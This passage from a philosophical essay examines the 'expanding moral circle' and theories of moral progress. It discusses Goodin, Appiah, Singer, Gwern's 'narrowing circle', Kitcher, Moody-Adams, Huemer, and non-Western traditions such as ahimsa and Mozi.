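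The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) argued that duties to compatriots need not rest on affection. A struggling swimmer is safer if one lifeguard is assigned to watch that stretch of beach than if every bather is vaguely responsible. Goodin thought states similarly divide up a duty that everyone owes to everyone. A government should therefore put its own citizens first, but if it tries to kill one of them, other governments must step in to protect her. This view justifies a good deal of national partiality while giving refugees one of the strongest claims on foreigners.

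### Appiah's cosmopolitan patriots

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah denies that people have to choose between loyalty and universal concern. His father Joe, a leader of Ghana's independence movement, was a devoted Ghanaian patriot and a proud Asante, but he also left his children an unfinished note telling them to remember that they were citizens of the world. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that we have obligations to people beyond our family and nation, and that we should value the particular ways of life that give people's lives meaning. Someone who values other people's attachments can hardly object to attachment itself, so a good cosmopolitan may love her own country and expect foreigners to love theirs.

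Several surveys and experiments suggest that people can combine concern for all humanity with local loyalties. For example, people who identify with all humanity support local causes just as strongly. But money spent on one group isn't available for another, so Appiah still has to say how much we owe strangers. He thinks everyone is entitled to the basic conditions of a decent life, that states have the main duty to provide them, and that each of us owes a fair share of what is lacking. He rejects Singer's more demanding view because he doesn't think the needs of distant people can always override a person's own projects, family and country.

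Singer's reply is about people who don't do their share. If ten children are drowning and ten adults are on the bank, each adult's fair share is one child. If five of the adults walk away, then on Appiah's view the other five may each save one child and go home, leaving five to drown. Appiah answers that he can't be required to derail his life to make up for everyone who does nothing. That is reasonable if making up the difference would take over one's life, but much less so if it would take another minute in the pond. His position is a good defence of partiality in general, but it leaves open how much partiality is too much.

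### Gods, ancestors and rats

Even if everyone agreed on how much a stranger should count, it wouldn't follow that the circle has been expanding. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2019), in *The narrowing circle*, argues that the usual story leaves out the beings that have lost standing, such as gods, the dead and sacred animals. Herodotus reports that before the battle of Marathon an Athenian runner said he had met the god Pan, who complained that the city was neglecting him. The Athenians believed the runner and built Pan a shrine. Greek and Roman families held on to land partly because their ancestors' tombs were on it. Modern Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint, and modern courts set aside the wishes of the dead. Snakes and other animals that people once held sacred are now treated as ordinary animals.

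Branwen thinks historians count each gain as progress and redefine each loss so that it doesn't count. This kind of selection can create the appearance of a trend. If twelve kinds of beings were each equally likely to gain or lose standing over a few centuries, the probability that at least four would gain is about 93 per cent. A historian looking for four examples of expansion would therefore nearly always find them, even without a trend.

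Branwen's examples differ greatly, though. Modern people mostly ignore Pan because they don't believe he exists. C. S. Lewis made the same point about witches: people stopped executing them because they stopped believing in them, and a man isn't humane for not setting mousetraps if he believes his house has no mice. It's also unclear how many of the gods were ever in the moral circle. If the Athenians built the shrine only because Pan could help or hurt them, they were treating him much as a farmer treats a useful ox, though Pan was more powerful than they were.

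A forum post summarising the essay, *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, suggests four reasons why beings drop out of the circle of moral concern. People stop believing in them, adopt a morality that doesn't cover them, find new ways to exploit them, or become more hostile to them. The post says that only the last clearly shows that a circle can shrink, and gives American prisoners as an example.

Prisoners and infants matter most to the claim that concern has widened to all humanity. *The Narrowing Circle* cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008, and raises the question of whether long solitary confinement is kinder than a flogging. It may not be, but eighteenth-century England hanged people for theft, so it is hard to say that prisoners have lost standing overall. Infants have gained standing. Early Roman law ordered fathers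 to kill badly deformed newborn sons, and today nearly every country treats killing a newborn as a serious crime.

Abortion is a harder case because people disagree about whether a fetus has interests. Opponents see a group losing protection because the people with power over it deny that it counts, as slaveholders once did, while supporters see women gaining control of their own bodies. Each side claims to be widening or deepening moral concern, and we can't settle which is right from the historical record. Among people already born, however, far more groups have gained standing than lost it over the past 250 years, and a random process would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

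### Progress without inclusion

Ruiz considers Branwen's cases and concludes that a shrinking circle is sometimes an improvement. People can extend concern too far, to things that have no welfare. Giving less weight to sacred objects, or to the supposed interests of a tribe or nation as distinct from those of its members, may leave people better off.

He also argues that much progress has nothing to do with who counts. People were mistaken about acts when they condemned homosexuality and interracial marriage, and when they saw no moral issue in sexual harassment at work. Societies have developed better ideas of consent, given less weight to honour and more to harm, and protected whistleblowers so that decent conduct no longer requires heroism. They have also learned that a being can matter without being to blame for what it does. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted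 them, which Branwen counts as a protection that animals have lost. Ruiz counts the end of such trials as progress, since a rat can suffer but can't commit a crime.

Ruiz then poses a dilemma for anyone who treats the expanding circle as a complete theory of moral progress. If "expanding the circle" means granting standing to beings who lacked it, the theory leaves out every change described in the last paragraph. If the phrase covers all those changes, it is only another name for moral progress and doesn't explain what the changes have in common.

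A middle course, which defines progress as giving people's interests more of the weight they deserve, doesn't escape the dilemma. On this definition, accepting homosexuality means giving more weight to gay people's interests. But a person can believe that gay people have full moral standing and still think their relationships sinful, so a change of mind about the acts is a separate change. The end of animal trials doesn't fit this definition either. The dilemma therefore succeeds against the complete theory, but few recent defenders of inclusion as moral progress hold that theory. Buchanan and Powell accept that there are several irreducible kinds of moral progress. Ruiz himself calls inclusion one important kind and doesn't deny that it has happened.

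### Judging the past by our own values

Any age that judges earlier ages by its own values will probably find that things have improved, even if moral change is random. If a society had a 10 per cent chance of changing its mind on each of 100 yes-or-no moral questions every 25 years, the expected share of its answers that match the original ones after *k* periods would be (1 + 0.8^*k*)/2.

| Years ago | Share of that age's answers that match ours |
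|---|---|
| 200 | 58% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 25 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

Moral views on slavery, torture and the treatment of women have mostly changed in one direction. To us this looks like steady progress towards the truth, but people who lived 200 years ago, if they could see our views, would think we had steadily moved away from it. The consistency of the change doesn't show that it was for the better.

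Many philosophers avoid the problem by starting from judgements that almost everyone now shares, such as that slavery is wrong. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that wide agreement is good evidence, though not proof, and that people can rely on it without first agreeing on a moral theory. But such agreement is often missing. In 2020 the Pew Research Center reported that 94 per cent of Swedes, but only 7 per cent of Nigerians, said society should accept homosexuality.

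Support for personal freedom, equality and tolerance is strongest where people are materially secure, well educated and well informed about one another. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth argues that this is a reason to trust those values. We wouldn't expect poverty, fear and isolation to help anyone discover truths in mathematics or science, and we have no reason to expect them to help in ethics. The argument doesn't depend on how many people hold these values, and it avoids circular reasoning because it judges the conditions under which people form their beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. On this argument, connectivity is a reason to trust the wider morality as well as a cause of it.

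Smyth's argument is strongest on tolerance at home and weaker on concern for foreigners. In Gallup's sharing task, neither wealth nor education was reliably associated with more generosity to distant people. Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world when the Nazis took power in 1933. Comfortable people may also overlook things that poor people know well, such as how much someone can depend on a cousin.

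### Solving problems and understanding concepts

Philip Kitcher tries to explain moral progress without appealing to moral truths independent of us. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he argues that early humans lived in small bands but responded to one another's needs only some of the time, and that the failures caused constant friction. Rules of conduct began as a remedy. On his account, morality is a kind of technology that improves by solving problems, just as ships improved without anyone knowing what a perfect ship would be.

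The answer then depends on which problems count. Runaway slaves were a problem for slaveholders that better patrols would have solved. Kitcher can reply that patrols do nothing about the original problem, people's failure to respond to others' needs. But an early band could solve that problem among its own members while raiding its neighbours. Buchanan and Powell reject attempts to reduce progress to how well morality performs its function, and with good reason, since an exclusive morality can work very well for the people it includes. In later work Kitcher adds that people should test complaints in discussions that include everyone affected. That would bring in the neighbours, but only because he has built inclusion into the method.

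The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams (1999) thinks moral progress comes from grasping more fully what a familiar idea such as justice or cruelty requires, and that reformers seldom need new ideas. On her view, we can judge slaveholders by their own standards. Many of them professed that all men are created equal and that cruelty is wrong, so abolitionists were showing them what their own beliefs required.

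But people can claim to understand a shared concept better while drawing opposite conclusions from it. Southern politicians said that liberty included the right to take one's slaves into any territory. Moody-Adams attributes much wrongdoing to a chosen ignorance of things that people could and should know, which fits the South fairly well. Most slave states restricted teaching enslaved people to read, and postmasters kept abolitionist pamphlets out of the mail, which suggests that defenders of slavery weren't confident in their understanding of liberty. Her account is much less useful for societies that never professed equality. Aristotle, for example, thought that some people were slaves by nature, so he had no need to ignore their enslavement.

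Hermann traces moral progress mainly to changing social conditions, and she finds Moody-Adams's account too intellectual and too focused on individuals. Hermann's own account in *The dynamics of moral progress* doesn't assume that there are independent moral truths.

### Does agreement point to truth?

Michael Huemer (2016) does believe in such truths, and he uses the history as evidence for them:

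1. Over several centuries, societies in most parts of the world have moved towards liberal values, by which he means the equal worth of persons, respect for the individual, and opposition to needless violence and coercion.
2. Changes on slavery, torture, war and the rights of women all point the same way, which would be a strange coincidence if moral change were arbitrary.
3. Evolution can't explain this, because genes change too slowly and natural selection favours tribal feeling.
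4. The best explanation is that liberal values are true, and that some people noticed this and gradually persuaded others.

Huemer was answering philosophers such as Sharon Street. She argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped our values to help our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those values also matched independent moral truths. Huemer's reply takes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence of equal concern and extends it to liberal values in general.

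Supporters of the debunking view have two good answers. Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that evolution could have produced liberal attitudes as a natural response to safety. Jeroen Hopster (2020) argued that several ordinary causes together explain the convergence better than moral truth does. Countries have developed similar economies and technologies, they have learned from the same catastrophes, and people in a globalising world need rules that strangers can accept. These causes could produce convergence even if liberal values were not true.

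The connections between countries make their moral convergence weaker evidence for moral truth. When physicists get the same number by unrelated methods, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. The countries that abolished slavery weren't independent in this way, as the links between their movements show. Huemer can fairly reply that germ theory also spread from a few laboratories and is true, but people can check germ theory with a microscope, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for the equal worth of persons. History seems to me to be compatible with Huemer's moral truths but to give them little independent support.

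### Is the story Western?

If separate civilisations had arrived at universal concern on their own, Huemer's argument would be much stronger, and the charge that the whole story is Western would be much weaker. That charge is serious, because Lecky traced the widening through European history and European governments later used it to justify conquest. Leopold II, for example, whose officials forced the Congolese to collect rubber, hosted an international conference against the African slave trade in 1889.

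But the idea isn't only European. The philosopher Karl Jaspers observed that universal ways of thinking appeared in Persia, India, China, the Near East and Greece within a few centuries of one another. According to *The Great Disembedding*, this happened without obvious mixing between the cultures. By about the fifth century BC, Jains and Buddhists in India were teaching *ahimsa*, or not harming any living being. The emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga, on India's east coast, around 260 BC. In an inscription, he regretted that 100,000 people had died and 150,000 had been deported. He also claimed to have provided medical treatment for people and animals, both in his own kingdom and in neighbouring ones.

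*Ahimsa* also contradicts Lecky's sequence, in which concern for animals comes last. Indians were protecting animals more than two thousand years before the constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, the practice of shunning people at the bottom of the caste order. People practised *ahimsa* partly to keep their own souls pure, which is a different motive from concern for animals. Ashoka kept Kalinga and warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them.

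In China, the argument between Vance and Francis dates back some 2,400 years. Mozi, who taught in the late fifth century BC, held that people should care about everyone impartially, and that rulers should regard other states as they do their own. He asked whether a soldier leaving for a distant war would rather trust his family to a friend who cares for others' families as for his own or to one who doesn't. He said even opponents of impartial care would choose the first friend. His argument shows that we want other people to be impartial, though a selfish person could want that too. Mencius, a follower of Confucius, replied a century later that impartial care amounted to denying one's own father. He thought concern should begin in the family and then extend to other people's parents and children.
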